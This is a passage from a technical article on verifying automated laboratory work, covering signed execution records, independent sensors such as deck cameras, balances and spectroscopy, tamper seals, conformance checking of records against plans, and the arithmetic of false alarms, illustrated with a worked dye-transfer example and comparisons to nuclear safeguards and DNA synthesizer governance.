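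The draft goes further than the 2011 text. ProPharma's *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version* lists audit trails as mandatory for systems that control processes or manage data, which would include the software that runs a liquid handler. *Annex 11 Draft*, an early analysis, adds that the draft calls for an alarm log that nobody can erase or switch off. A stalled pump would then leave an entry even if the operator didn't want one, so this requirement addresses omission more directly than the American clause does, though the manufacturer still writes the log itself.

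Binding EU rules for veterinary medicines have applied since 16 July 2026. Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers* explains that the rules turn earlier guidance into law and include an annex on computerised systems and data integrity.

Deleting an old record from a hash chain looks like tampering, even if its retention period has ended. Crosby and Wallach's trees let the owner delete records without appearing to tamper with them. The owner labels each record, and every hash higher in the tree also covers a summary of the labels below it. A laboratory could label records with the year in which it may delete them. When it removes a branch in 2034, it keeps the branch's hash and summary, which prove that the laboratory no longer had to keep any record in the branch.

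## Checking the material and the movement with independent sensors

The records of a dye run can be genuine, complete and in order while the dye itself is wrong. Suppose the undiluted dye should have an absorbance of 2.0, so that a correct run gives 0.50 in well B1. The technician who fills A1 picks up a bottle that a colleague has already diluted to half strength. LH-0417 and the plate reader then sign four records:

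1. 50 µL moved from A1 to B1 (500 motor steps at 0.1 µL each).
2. 150 µL moved from A2 to B1.
3. Five mixing cycles in B1.
4. Absorbance of B1 at 520 nm: 0.25.

All four match the approved plan, including the last, because the plan fixes the wavelength but not the result. Signatures and proofs of execution protect a value only after it has been digitized. "A1" in the record means the place where the robot lowered its tip, and nobody measured what was there.

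Hospitals have the same problem with blood samples. In the UK's annual report on transfusion errors, Rosa, Bolton-Maggs and Molloy count 992 near misses in 2025 in which a tube's label and the blood inside belonged to different people. Staff had printed at least 128 of those labels from an electronic system, which did not prevent the mismatch. A laboratory can spot the mistake when the blood group differs from the patient's earlier results. But 49 cases were discovered only after testing had finished, often because a clinician found the results odd. The laboratory had missed them because the two people shared a blood group or it had no earlier sample to compare.

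A laboratory therefore has to test the contents against something other than the label. Different sensors respond to different faults:

| Fault in the dye run | Deck camera | Balance under B1's plate | Spectrum of A1 | Tip count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-strength dye in A1 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Wrong tip rack on the deck | Usually | Only if the volume changes | No | No |
| Blocked tip, nothing delivered | No | Yes | No | No |
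| Technician adds dye without a record | No | Yes, if it is recording | No | Yes, if the tip came from the rack |

### Sensors with their own key and power

If the balance has its own key, malware on LH-0417's controller can't change the recorded weight. The balance also needs its own power supply, such as a battery, so that it keeps recording when the liquid handler is off. Otherwise, an operator could switch off both and add dye by hand without the balance recording it.

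Nuclear inspectors already use independent sensors, since a plant's operator has constant access to the equipment that monitors it. The International Atomic Energy Agency collects data from over 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors. Its newer cameras have long-lasting batteries, housings that show tampering and three layers of cryptographic protection.

Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues point out in *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance* that a camera will sign a picture of a photograph that someone has put in front of the lens. One remedy is to place several cameras so that each is in another's view. Another is to light the scene in an unpredictable pattern and check that the pattern appears in the image, which works like a nonce for the physical scene. Baldwin and colleagues built a mock-up with lamps of four wavelengths and could see a blue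 spot on the target in a brightly lit room, but had yet to write the software to find such spots automatically. Over a pipetting deck, the pattern would show that the camera had a live view, but not what was in A1.

### What is on the deck

An agent that runs a robot remotely cannot look at the deck. In *La Agente Óptima*, Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) connected an agent to a flow-chemistry robot through a program called RoBridge. RoBridge does not start any chemistry until a technician, logged in at the robot's own computer, has certified which vial is where. This makes someone in the room responsible for the layout, but the technician can still mix up two vials.

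A camera can check part of the technician's statement. Tecan's DeckCheck, which comes with some of its liquid handlers, compares a photograph of the loaded deck with a stored one. *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (Qiu, Kamrany and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tecan's manual lists several differences DeckCheck cannot flag, including the wrong type of tip and a plate rotated 180 degrees. On a 96-well plate, that rotation puts well H12 where the robot expects A1.

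Qiu and colleagues built a checker for a cheaper machine, the Opentrons Flex. A webcam costing about $60 stands outside the robot, with no connection to the controller. Software divides each image into 14 regions, identifies the equipment in each and compares it with a stored layout. This takes about two seconds on a laptop. A mismatch appears on the screen but does not stop the run, so someone has to notice it.

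In the main test, an operator set up the deck correctly for a respiratory virus assay, and the checker examined 29 images of it. In the regions that required an exact match, it identified 331 of 348 correctly (95.1%). Over all regions, it wrongly flagged 17 of 406. Fifteen of those errors came from one position, where the software confused two similar aluminium blocks, so more than half of the images contained a false alarm.

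A second test used 154 images of the same layout, from three camera positions under two kinds of lighting. The software made 2,107 of 2,156 classifications correctly (97.7%), and the errors again came in clusters. From one position under one kind of lighting, it misidentified the block in all 25 images. From another, it mistook a tip rack for a deep-well plate in 22 of 26. A second camera or a different lamp might have helped, but more pictures from the same place would not have.

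These tests used correct decks, so they measure false alarms, not how many real mistakes the checker catches. The team shows one deck with a misplaced tip rack, which the checker flagged, but gives no detection rate. The checker also doesn't detect liquid volumes, single missing tips or faults during pipetting. It probably misses a turned plate as well, because the team trained it on flipped and rotated images.

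The checker chooses whichever stored protocol best fits the deck, so a deck set up correctly for the wrong experiment could pass. For an audit, the verifier should instead supply the layout from the approved plan.

### How much liquid moved

A balance can measure a transfer only if the liquid comes from outside the plate being weighed, because moving liquid within one plate does not change the plate's weight. In the dye run, A1 and A2 would therefore have to be in a separate plate from B1. The balance also has to take a reading after each step, because if the pump delivers 40 µL of dye and 160 µL of water, the final gain is still about 200 mg, as in a correct run. Even with these readings, the balance cannot detect whether the liquid went into B1 or the well beside it.

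Pressure sensors inside the pipetting channels give a more direct view. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Hamilton's machines record the pressure in each channel over time and compare the curve with the expected range for that type of liquid. A blocked tip or air drawn into the tip changes the curve. Dilute dye flows much like water, so the curve probably would not reveal that one had been swapped for the other. These sensors come with machines that cost $100,000 to $300,000, while the Opentrons OT-2, which many academic laboratories use, has none.

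AEGIS is an attempt to fill that gap with a webcam. Before a run, a language model reads the protocol's code and checks it against 22 rules, such as using a fresh tip between a sample and a control. All five models that Setty and colleagues tried caught all 13 errors planted in a set of 24 protocols. The best three each raised one false alarm. During the run, the camera watches the pipette:

1. Software picks out four images of the tip for each transfer: drawing up liquid, moving, dispensing and afterwards.
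2. A statistical model built only from normal transfers scores how unusual the four images look. It adjusts to the day's lighting using the first six wells, which it assumes are normal.
3. Unusual transfers go to a vision-language model, which alone decides whether to pause the robot.

The team first tested the scoring step without the vision-language model, scoring each plate with a model built from the other plates. The scoring step caught 23 of 36 planted failures and raised false alarms on 6 of 10 normal wells. It did best when most of the liquid stayed in the tip, catching all three cases where three quarters remained but only one of three where one quarter remained. It caught one of six air bubbles. With a smaller pipette, it caught only 31% of failures.

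The live test had five runs per condition. The default mode sent only unusual transfers to the vision-language model, while the other mode sent every transfer after the first six wells.

| Planted failure | Liquid | Caught in default mode | Caught when the model saw every transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some liquid left in the tip | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Some liquid left in the tip | Yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
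| Some liquid left in the tip | Water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| No liquid drawn up | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| No tip | Red dye | 5 of 5 | Not run |

There was one false pause, on a normal well of water. The rates are very uncertain with so few runs, and three out of five is compatible with a true rate from 23% to 88%. Checking every transfer would cost about $10 for a 96-well plate, compared with $1.63 in the default mode. The robot stopped about 13 seconds after a failed transfer, which can be too late to protect the next well if the protocol reuses the tip.

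For the dye run, AEGIS would be most useful in step 1, although the team has not tested the mid-sized pipette that would suit 50 µL. Step 2 moves water, which AEGIS nearly always missed in the live test. AEGIS would probably also miss the 40 µL transfer caused by a wrong calibration constant, because the tip would empty normally and the only visible sign would be a slightly shorter column of dye on the way to B1.

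AEGIS is also less independent than the deck checker, because it relies on the robot's own report of when each command finished to select which images to analyze. A compromised controller could therefore cause it to analyze the wrong ones. Both systems use ordinary webcams, which have no signing keys. They are suitable for catching honest mistakes, but evidence against a dishonest operator would require a protected camera like the IAEA's.

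### Which liquid it was

An instrument can identify the dye by measuring how much light it absorbs at many wavelengths and comparing the curve with a reference. A single wavelength is not enough because two dyes can absorb equally at 520 nm, but their curves usually differ in shape. The half-strength dye gives the right shape at half the height, so the plan also needs a tolerance for height, such as an undiluted absorbance of 1.9 to 2.1 at 520 nm.

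If someone measures A1 at 09:00 and the robot draws from it at 10:14, the contents could change in between. *Towards Hardware-Governed Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (Srimokla and Petrie, 2026) proposes measuring reagents as they flow through the machine. It compares near-infrared spectroscopy, which measures absorbed light and is relatively cheap, with Raman spectroscopy, which measures scattered laser light and is more accurate but more expensive.

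Even a good sensor sometimes gives a bad reading. In Möller and colleagues' flow-chemistry campaign, the robot's analysis reported a yield of 25.0% for one experiment but marked the result as failed, so the agent's program left the number out and stopped. When the operator had it repeat the experiment under the same conditions, the analysis passed and gave 48.5%. A record of the first yield without the failure mark would have been misleading even with a valid signature. A signed reading should therefore include the sensor's quality checks, and a laboratory can test the sensor by measuring a reference sample in the same run.

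### Counting tips and reagents

The technician who adds 50 µL of dye to B1 in maintenance mode leaves no record, but does use up supplies. A stock count can therefore provide the independent record that Zhao calls for:

unexplained use = opening stock + deliveries − recorded use − closing stock

Suppose a full rack holds 96 tips, and the dye run uses one for each transfer and one for mixing. The records account for three tips, so 93 should remain. If a camera finds 92, the unexplained use is 96 + 0 − 3 − 92 = 1. Likewise, a bottle that started with 10,000 µL of dye should hold 9,950 µL after the run. If it holds 9,900 µL, another 50 µL is unaccounted for. These discrepancies give an auditor a reason to investigate and an interval to examine, but they don't show who took the dye or where it went.

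Tips are easier to count than liquid because they come in whole numbers. If 25 legitimate transfers each run over by 2 µL, which is within tolerance, they could also account for a missing 50 µL, and an open bottle loses water by evaporation. A laboratory should therefore weigh its bottles after every run instead of once a month. It also has to count the tips physically in stock, because software that subtracts one tip for each command only duplicates the log and cannot reveal the use of a tip that nobody recorded.

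A careful operator can defeat the count by bringing in extra tips and dye. Nuclear safeguards address the same problem by controlling the boundary of each area where material is accounted for. *Containment and Surveillance* (2021) explains that the treaty rules let inspectors use physical containment to define these areas, concentrate their measurements at key points and, where the detailed arrangements allow it, install their own seals and cameras. In a laboratory, the boundary could be a locked enclosure around the instrument and its supplies, with a camera on the door.

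Suppliers can provide an independent count of the materials a laboratory buys. *Reagent Supply-Chain Structure for Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (Rossa, 2026) surveyed nine vendors and found that the more capable models that need little skill all depend on proprietary supplies. The vendor's sales records could be compared with the laboratory's reported use. This would be much harder for pipette tips and food colouring, which are available from many sellers.

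### Seals and switches on the case

Some faults begin inside the instrument, out of a deck camera's view. A seal across the case can show that someone has opened it. IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards* describes two types, metal and fibre-optic. Inspectors use each metal seal once, then send it back to the agency, which checks that it is the original and that nobody has tampered with it. Fibre-optic seals stay in place, and each has a unique pattern. Inspectors photograph the pattern after fitting the seal and compare that photograph with a new one on every later visit.

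A seal shows that someone opened the case between two inspections, but not when or why. A switch on the door can record the time, if it has its own power and signs what it detects. Neither detects someone pouring the wrong liquid into A1, since that doesn't require opening the case. Repairs also break seals, so a laboratory needs a signed record of each service visit. It also needs someone other than the operator to fit the new seal, because an operator with spare seals could hide an opening by replacing the broken one.

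### A DNA synthesizer that combines the checks

Srimokla and Petrie's April 2026 design is for benchtop machines that make DNA to order. It must guard against two threats. An operator might request a dangerous sequence, or might get approval for a harmless one and then tamper with the machine so that it makes something else. Screening software and a regulator's signature address the first threat, using methods adapted from proposals for governing AI chips. Neither helps with the second, because the request and the approval are both genuine.

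For that threat, Srimokla and Petrie add physical checks with separate keys:

- **Cartridges.** Each reagent cartridge contains a chip that signs every dispensing operation. A counter that cannot run backwards exposes the reuse of a genuine chip with other contents. The chips use public-key signatures, so a compromised synthesizer cannot forge cartridges that other machines would accept.
- **Sensors.** Flow and pressure sensors each have their own secure chip and sign their own readings.
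- **Schedule.** Before the run, a separate processor inside the machine commits to which reagent will flow through which channel, and when. It compares the signed readings with this schedule, and on a mismatch it stops the run and can destroy the partial product.
- **Case.** The enclosure shows signs of opening, and opening it can also invalidate the cartridge's identity.

The schedule would also be useful in an ordinary laboratory. For the dye run, LH-0417 could commit in advance to 50 µL through the dye channel, then 150 µL through the water channel, and no other flow. Any extra flow would then be a divergence, even without a matching command, and nobody could rewrite the expected readings afterwards to fit the real ones. The cartridge's counter also serves as a stock count that the operator cannot edit.

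This is a preliminary design, and Srimokla and Petrie report no prototype, detection rate or false alarm rate. False alarms matter because the machine may destroy its product in response. A sensor that raised false alarms as often as the scoring step in AEGIS would make the machine unusable.

Srimokla and Petrie designed the system to stop "mid-resource" attackers, such as skilled hobbyists or small teams with access to a machine shop. They say that it is not secure against highly sophisticated adversaries such as well-resourced states, and that a well-resourced attacker with long physical access could probably defeat any particular sensor or seal. If a regulator's signing key leaks, an attacker can authorise any sequence, although requiring signatures from several regulators would reduce this risk. The design also does not protect against someone who builds a synthesizer from scratch.

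## Comparing the record with the plan and acting on a difference

By the end of the dye run, the laboratory has a signed plan, execution records, boot reports and log heads, and perhaps readings from a balance. The verifier has to establish whether they agree. It should check that the records are genuine before it looks at the values, because a record of 50 µL proves nothing if anyone could have written it. A sensible order is:

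1. Check the signature on each record, trace the signing key's certificate to the laboratory or manufacturer, and look for the key on a recent list of revoked certificates.
2. Find the boot report that each record refers to, check its signature and nonce, and compare its hashes with the reference values in force on that date.
3. Check that the counter numbers have no gaps, and that the log under the witness's latest head includes every record.
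4. Check the approver's signature and authority, the plan hash in each record, and whether each step started before the approval expired.
5. Match each record to one step of the plan.
6. Check the order of the steps, then compare each measured value with its tolerance and each total with its limit.

The first two checks need fresh information. If an operator can stop new revocation lists from reaching the verifier, a stolen key will keep passing. KYR-Bio, a hackathon prototype by Chew for checking the credentials of people who order synthetic DNA, checks that its revocation list is fresh as a separate step. Verifier software can also have flaws, and *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) describes one in an open-source verifier. A laboratory can test its own verifier by giving it last week's boot report, which it should reject.

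The verifier should finish all six checks even if an early one fails, and report each result separately, much as Sokolov separates authorisation from the state of the computer. If the boot report fails its check but the values match the plan, an investigator needs to know both.

### Matching steps that may run in parallel

Matching records to planned steps is easy when both carry step numbers, but harder when steps repeat, the plan branches, or a controller records only positions. Researchers who study business process logs call this problem conformance checking, and *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) describes alignments as the state-of-the-art technique. An alignment pairs recorded events with planned steps so that as few as possible remain unmatched. Each unmatched item is either a planned step with no record or a recorded event that was not in the plan.

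Suppose the records show the dye, the water and the reading, but no mixing. A program that compares the plan and the record line by line reports two errors, because it finds the reading at step 3, where the mixing should be, and nothing at step 4. A program that aligns the two lists matches the reading to step 4 and reports only that step 3 is missing.

Steps 1 and 2 of the dye run may happen in either order, or at the same time if the liquid handler has two pipetting channels. The records might then look like this:

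| Step | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dye | 10:14:03 | 10:14:09 |
| 2. Water | 10:14:07 | 10:14:15 |
| 3. Mixing | 10:14:12 | 10:14:30 |

A program that sorts the records by start time gets the order 1, 2, 3 and finds nothing wrong. But the mixing started three seconds before all the water had arrived. Siddiqui, van der Aalst and Schuster (2025), in *Computing Alignments for Partially-ordered Traces Through Petri Net Unfoldings*, avoid this error by treating one event as earlier than another only if it ended before the other started. For every pair of steps where the plan requires a before b, the verifier therefore tests:

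end of a < start of b

Steps 1 and 2 overlap, which the plan allows. Step 1 ended before step 3 started, so that pair passes, but the pair of steps 2 and 3 fails.

If a and b ran on different instruments, the verifier should add the largest likely difference between their clocks to the left side. If the clocks can differ by up to two seconds, a plate reader whose record shows a start at 10:14:31 may or may not have started after mixing that was recorded as ending at 10:14:30. The verifier should mark this pair as undecided and look for other evidence, such as the hash of the mixing record inside the plate reader's record.

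Testing pairs also takes much less computing. Ten independent transfers can happen in 3,628,800 different orders, and *FoldA* (2025) explains that the search can become unmanageably large when a method explores all such orders. If one mixing step has to follow all ten transfers, the verifier needs only ten comparisons. A full alignment is worth the extra work for plans with branches or unlabelled steps. Siddiqui and colleagues found their method faster than an older one when many steps ran in parallel, but slower when few did.

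### Four altered versions of the dye run

In each version below, every check passes except where the table shows a problem. The liquid handler and the plate reader have separate counters, so LH-0417's three records should be numbered 1041 to 1043.

| Change | What the evidence establishes | Innocent explanations | Hostile explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record for step 1 shows 45 µL | LH-0417's key signed a value 3 µL below the lower limit | The motor stalled, or software rounded or converted the volume wrongly | Someone changed the command or the firmware |
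| An extra signed transfer of 50 µL from A1 to B1 follows step 2 | LH-0417's key signed a transfer that is not in the plan | The orchestrator repeated a command, or the transfer belongs to another run | Someone added dye without approval |
| The counters run 1041, 1042, 1044 | The counter advanced once without a record reaching the verifier | The power failed before signing, or the network lost the record | Someone withheld a record |
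| The values are correct, but the boot state is unknown | The signed values match the plan, but nobody has vouched for the software that wrote them | An update is missing from the reference values | Modified firmware copied the approved values into its records |

For the 45 µL transfer, the investigator should first check the parameters the controller received. If it received 45,000 nL, the command was wrong before it arrived, and the investigator should then compare the agent's tool call with the logs of the orchestrator and the instrument PC. If the controller received 50,000 nL but the encoder counted only 450 steps, the controller or the pump is the likely cause. The absorbance of B1 gives a separate check. If undiluted dye reads 2.0, then 45 µL of it in 150 µL of water should read 0.46 (2.0 × 45/195), while 50 µL would read 0.50. A reading of 0.50 would therefore cast doubt on the record.

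The record of the extra transfer includes a plan hash and perhaps a command identifier. If the hash belongs to another plan, the liquid handler may have been working on another run and used the wrong plate. If the identifier is the same as for step 1, the orchestrator probably resent the command after a lost confirmation. Du and colleagues would prevent this by having software check what happened before resending a command. If neither field explains the transfer, the investigator should find out who had access to the orchestrator at that time. B1 should now read 0.80, because it contains 100 µL of dye in a total of 250 µL.

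The hash chain helps to explain the missing number, because record 1044 includes the hash of the record before it:

- If it contains the hash of record 1042, the controller probably never finished record 1043. This fits a power failure, and a signed restart note would support that explanation.
- If it contains an unfamiliar hash, record 1043 existed. The investigator should ask for the instrument's own copy, whose hash has to match.

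In the last version, the correct values are not reassuring, because anyone who modified the firmware to falsify records would make it write the approved numbers. The investigator should find which boot log entry changed and ask the vendor whether the new hash belongs to a genuine release. If other instruments of the same model changed on the same day, an update is more likely. A balance reading and the absorbance of B1 can support this one result, but they don't make LH-0417's other records trustworthy.

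### Small deviations that add up

If a pump delivers 48 µL instead of 50 µL to each of 96 wells, every transfer is within the 2 µL tolerance, but the plate receives 192 µL less dye than planned. In serial dilutions, the error can compound. If a laboratory plans five fourfold dilutions but mixes 48 µL of sample with 152 µL of water each time, each step gives 24% of the previous concentration instead of 25%, and the final sample is 18% too weak (1 − 0.96⁵).

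The verifier can catch the first problem by adding up the differences between measured and approved volumes:

total deviation = (measured₁ − approved₁) + … + (measured₉₆ − approved₉₆)

Random errors largely cancel out. If the errors in each transfer are independent with a standard deviation of 1 µL, the total for 96 transfers has a standard deviation of about 9.8 µL (√96 × 1 µL). A pump with only random errors will therefore rarely be more than 30 µL out over a plate. A pump that also delivers 0.5 µL too little each time will be about 48 µL out, so a limit of 30 µL on the total error will usually expose it. For serial dilutions, the plan needs a limit on the final concentration.

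*LabGuard* (2026) describes software that tracks the contents, volume, temperature and capacity of each container, and checks the source, destination and planned volume before a transfer. This could stop a transfer that would overfill a well, but the check relies on planned volumes, not measured ones.

### Why nearly every alarm is false

Suppose a laboratory makes 10,000 records a day and the verifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the correct ones. That gives ten false alarms a day. If there is one real divergence in 100 days and the verifier catches it, then over that period:

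- false alarms = 10 × 100 = 1,000
- real alarms = 1
- share of alarms that are real = 1/1,001, or about 0.1%

If each alarm takes 15 minutes to investigate, staff spend two and a half hours a day on alarms, or about 250 hours for each real divergence. If the verifier catches only 64% of divergences, as the scoring step in AEGIS did with failed transfers, about one alarm in 1,560 is real. The false-alarm rate would have to fall below one in a million for an alarm to be more likely real than false.

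Stefan Axelsson described this problem for computer security in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that his warning still holds. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite measurements from one large security centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts came from real attacks. Analysts facing so many false alerts start to suppress whole categories of alert or look only at those marked severe, and attackers can exploit the gaps.

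An alarm is much more likely to be real if a second source of evidence confirms it. Suppose a balance also wrongly flags 1% of correct transfers, independently of the verifier. Over the 100 days, both would flag the same correct transfer only about ten times. If both also flag the real divergence, about one in 11 of their joint alarms is real. Their errors may not be completely independent, because someone who knocks the bench could disturb both the balance and the pipette.

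### Ranking alarms without losing the rare one

A laboratory that cannot investigate every alarm might rank them all and work down the list until time runs out, rather than ignore those below a certain score. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) assumed that analysts would work this way and tested five ranking rules on eight sets of computer security alerts. They scored each rule by the chance that a randomly chosen real alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5. A weighted combination scored 0.92 on average, compared with 0.72 for ranking by severity alone.

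If these figures held in the example laboratory, an average of fewer than one of the day's ten false alarms would rank above the real alarm, compared with about three when ranking by severity. They may not hold there, because only one of the eight sets came from a real company's network and none came from a laboratory.

One of the successful rules ranked alerts higher when several different kinds occurred on the same machine within a short time. In the dye run, a missing counter number, an unknown boot state and a 45 µL transfer, all on LH-0417 within an hour, would go to the top of the list. Ranking alerts by rarity did not do significantly better than chance, so a laboratory shouldn't assume that a rare alert is real or that a frequent one is harmless.

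Uetz and colleagues point out that attackers can exploit a ranking by spreading out their actions so that the alerts look unrelated, or by setting off conspicuous false alarms elsewhere. A partial defence is to investigate some low-ranked alarms at random. Suppose staff check the top three of 11 alarms each day and one of the other eight, chosen at random. If an attacker's alarm is among those eight every day, staff have a 12.5% chance of checking it on any one day and a 74% chance of checking it at least once in ten days.

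Staff should look at every alarm caused by an invalid signature or by a log that contradicts the chain head recorded by the witness, whatever its ranking. *Risk Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models* (2026) notes that alerts differ in reliability. Sensor noise can easily push a volume reading past its limit, but it cannot produce an invalid signature or a contradictory log. When staff find a harmless cause, they should correct it, or suppress the alarm for that exact case only and set a date to review the decision.

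A long period without real alarms could mean that nothing went wrong or that the verifier misses most faults. Zhang and colleagues propose testing safety checks with deliberate faults, and reporting the share of hazardous actions intercepted separately from the share of normal actions wrongly blocked. A laboratory could test its verifier this way by having someone plant a 45 µL transfer every week without telling the reviewers.

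### When to check, and what to do next

A check of an execution record detects a fault without preventing it, because the liquid has already moved. The timing of the check determines how much the laboratory can still save:

| When the verifier checks | If step 1 delivers 45 µL | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| After each step | The run stops before the water goes in | Every step waits for the verifier, and a false alarm can stop an instrument |
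| At a hold point before an irreversible step | The run stops before B1's contents touch an irreplaceable sample | Only the marked steps wait, but the laboratory may lose the work since the last hold point |
| At the end of the run | The laboratory can only reject the result | No waiting, but the laboratory may lose the whole run |

If each check takes two seconds, checking 10,000 steps a day adds over five and a half hours of waiting across all the instruments. Checking only at 100 hold points adds less than three and a half minutes. For an experiment with coloured water, which is cheap and easy to replace, a check at the end of the run is enough. For most other experiments, hold points before irreversible steps are probably the best compromise. The label that Zhang and colleagues require on irreversible operations can also trigger a request for higher approval.

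Even a check during the run takes effect after some delay, as with AEGIS. Setty and colleagues wrote their test protocols so that the robot discarded its tip after each well, which let it stop before contaminating the next well.

Stopping can also do harm, because a heated mixture may keep reacting and a biological sample may spoil. For each hold point, the plan should specify what the instrument does while a person investigates, such as cooling the mixture or returning the sample to a refrigerator.

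The response should fit the evidence. A 45 µL transfer justifies repeating the well, and a missing record justifies withholding the result until someone explains the gap. After an unknown boot state, the laboratory should stop using the instrument for disputed work and save its logs before restarting it. If someone may have copied the key, the laboratory also has to revoke it. Whoever closes an alarm should sign the reason and enter it in the log, because otherwise an operator could hide a problem by dismissing the alarm, without falsifying any records.

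### Who runs the verifier, who pays and who sees the protocol

Running the verifier in the laboratory costs the least, but the laboratory may have reasons to ignore an alarm. A customer, by contrast, might cite a trivial difference as a reason not to pay. The instrument vendor knows the correct firmware hashes but would be judging its own products. An outside auditor is more independent, although less so if the laboratory chooses and pays the auditor.

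Checks of signatures, hashes and tolerances give the same result on any computer that applies the same rules, so the laboratory, its customers and auditors don't have to agree on a single verifier. The laboratory can check every record each day, and a customer or auditor can repeat the checks on a sample of the records. They all need the same version of the rules and reference values, so the laboratory should sign and date each version.

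The verifier's software should also be separate from the orchestrator's. If both use the same faulty code to convert millilitres to microlitres, the plan and the record may contain the same wrong volume. *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (2026) applies a similar principle before a run. One AI model translates a protocol into robot commands, and a different model checks the commands for completeness, correct parameters and correct order. After the run, comparing values such as 45 and 48 requires only ordinary code.

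Staff time is the main burden. A large cloud laboratory can spread two and a half hours of daily investigation over many customers, but a small university group may have nobody to do it. A funder or regulator that requires signed records could reasonably help pay for a shared verifier.

The actual values that the verifier needs may reveal a confidential protocol. One solution is to run the verifier inside the laboratory, on hardware that the operator does not control, and release only the results. Another is to add random data to each step of the plan and hash it separately, as in the log, so that the laboratory can reveal only the disputed step. Chew's prototype leaves biological sequences, prompts and reviewers' notes out of its audit log, which protects confidential work but gives an investigator less information.

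### RAND's proposal for biological design tools

On 15 June 2026, RAND, a US research organisation, published *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026), a proposal that addresses the same questions for AI software that designs new biological materials. A company that makes DNA to order cannot easily tell whether a customer designed a sequence for a safe purpose. The records that design tools keep are easy to change and differ from tool to tool.

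Berke and colleagues propose a common record of the design process that works across tools. It would combine signing keys held in hardware, a hash chain and an append-only log. They consider these components mature and proven in related fields, and see three larger barriers:

- No organisation or set of rules exists to run the shared infrastructure.
- An audit requirement would burden some researchers much more than others.
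- Institutions have limited capacity to review the records and act on them.

They therefore recommend that policymakers commission a governance design before anyone invests more in the technology. Meanwhile, groups of DNA suppliers would test voluntary submission of audit trails, regulators would assess what the system means for the rules on research that could be misused, and tool developers would identify problems integrating it.

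All three barriers would also affect signed laboratory records, and the alarm arithmetic shows how quickly reviewers could have more alarms than they can handle. The technology is less ready for laboratories than for design software. Design software can use the secure chip in an ordinary computer, but many instrument controllers have no protected key or cannot prove what software they started. A design record ends before synthesis, so it cannot show what a machine made.

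Better information might make each review quicker. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, proposed a standard format for sharing details of biological designs. NTI (2025) argues that this context would help reviewers assess risks more effectively. But the format would also give them more to read.

### Whether to pay for interlocks or records first

A laboratory with a limited budget may have to choose between signing its records and preventing dangerous commands. Du and colleagues make a strong case for prevention, advising laboratories to treat an agent as a fallible operator and never rely on it as a safety controller. Where possible, the firmware or control system should enforce limits on movement, speed and exposure by rejecting any request outside the permitted range. A gateway can let the agent read most settings but change only those it needs to, and a shared lock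 can stop two programs from controlling one instrument at the same time.

Preventive measures, such as limits in the controller, work the first time something goes wrong and don't depend on anyone reading an alarm. If an agent requests 500 µL for a well that holds 300 µL, a controller limit prevents the spill. A signed record would only document the spill afterward, and staff might miss the alert among many false alarms.

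Interlocks are much less useful against a wrong command within the permitted range. If the plan specifies 50 µL of coloured water, no sensible safety limit would block a command for 40 µL. An outside customer also can't see whether the interlocks were on, and an operator who owns the instrument may be able to disable them. Signed records at least partly address both problems. Du and colleagues also propose logging who made each request and any operator override.

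Where a mistake could injure someone or release something hazardous, interlocks and access control should come first. A laboratory that works only for itself with harmless materials may need little more than ordinary logs, with log heads sent to a witness at very little cost. Signed records cost much more but are worth it when outsiders have to rely on the results and have reason to doubt the laboratory.
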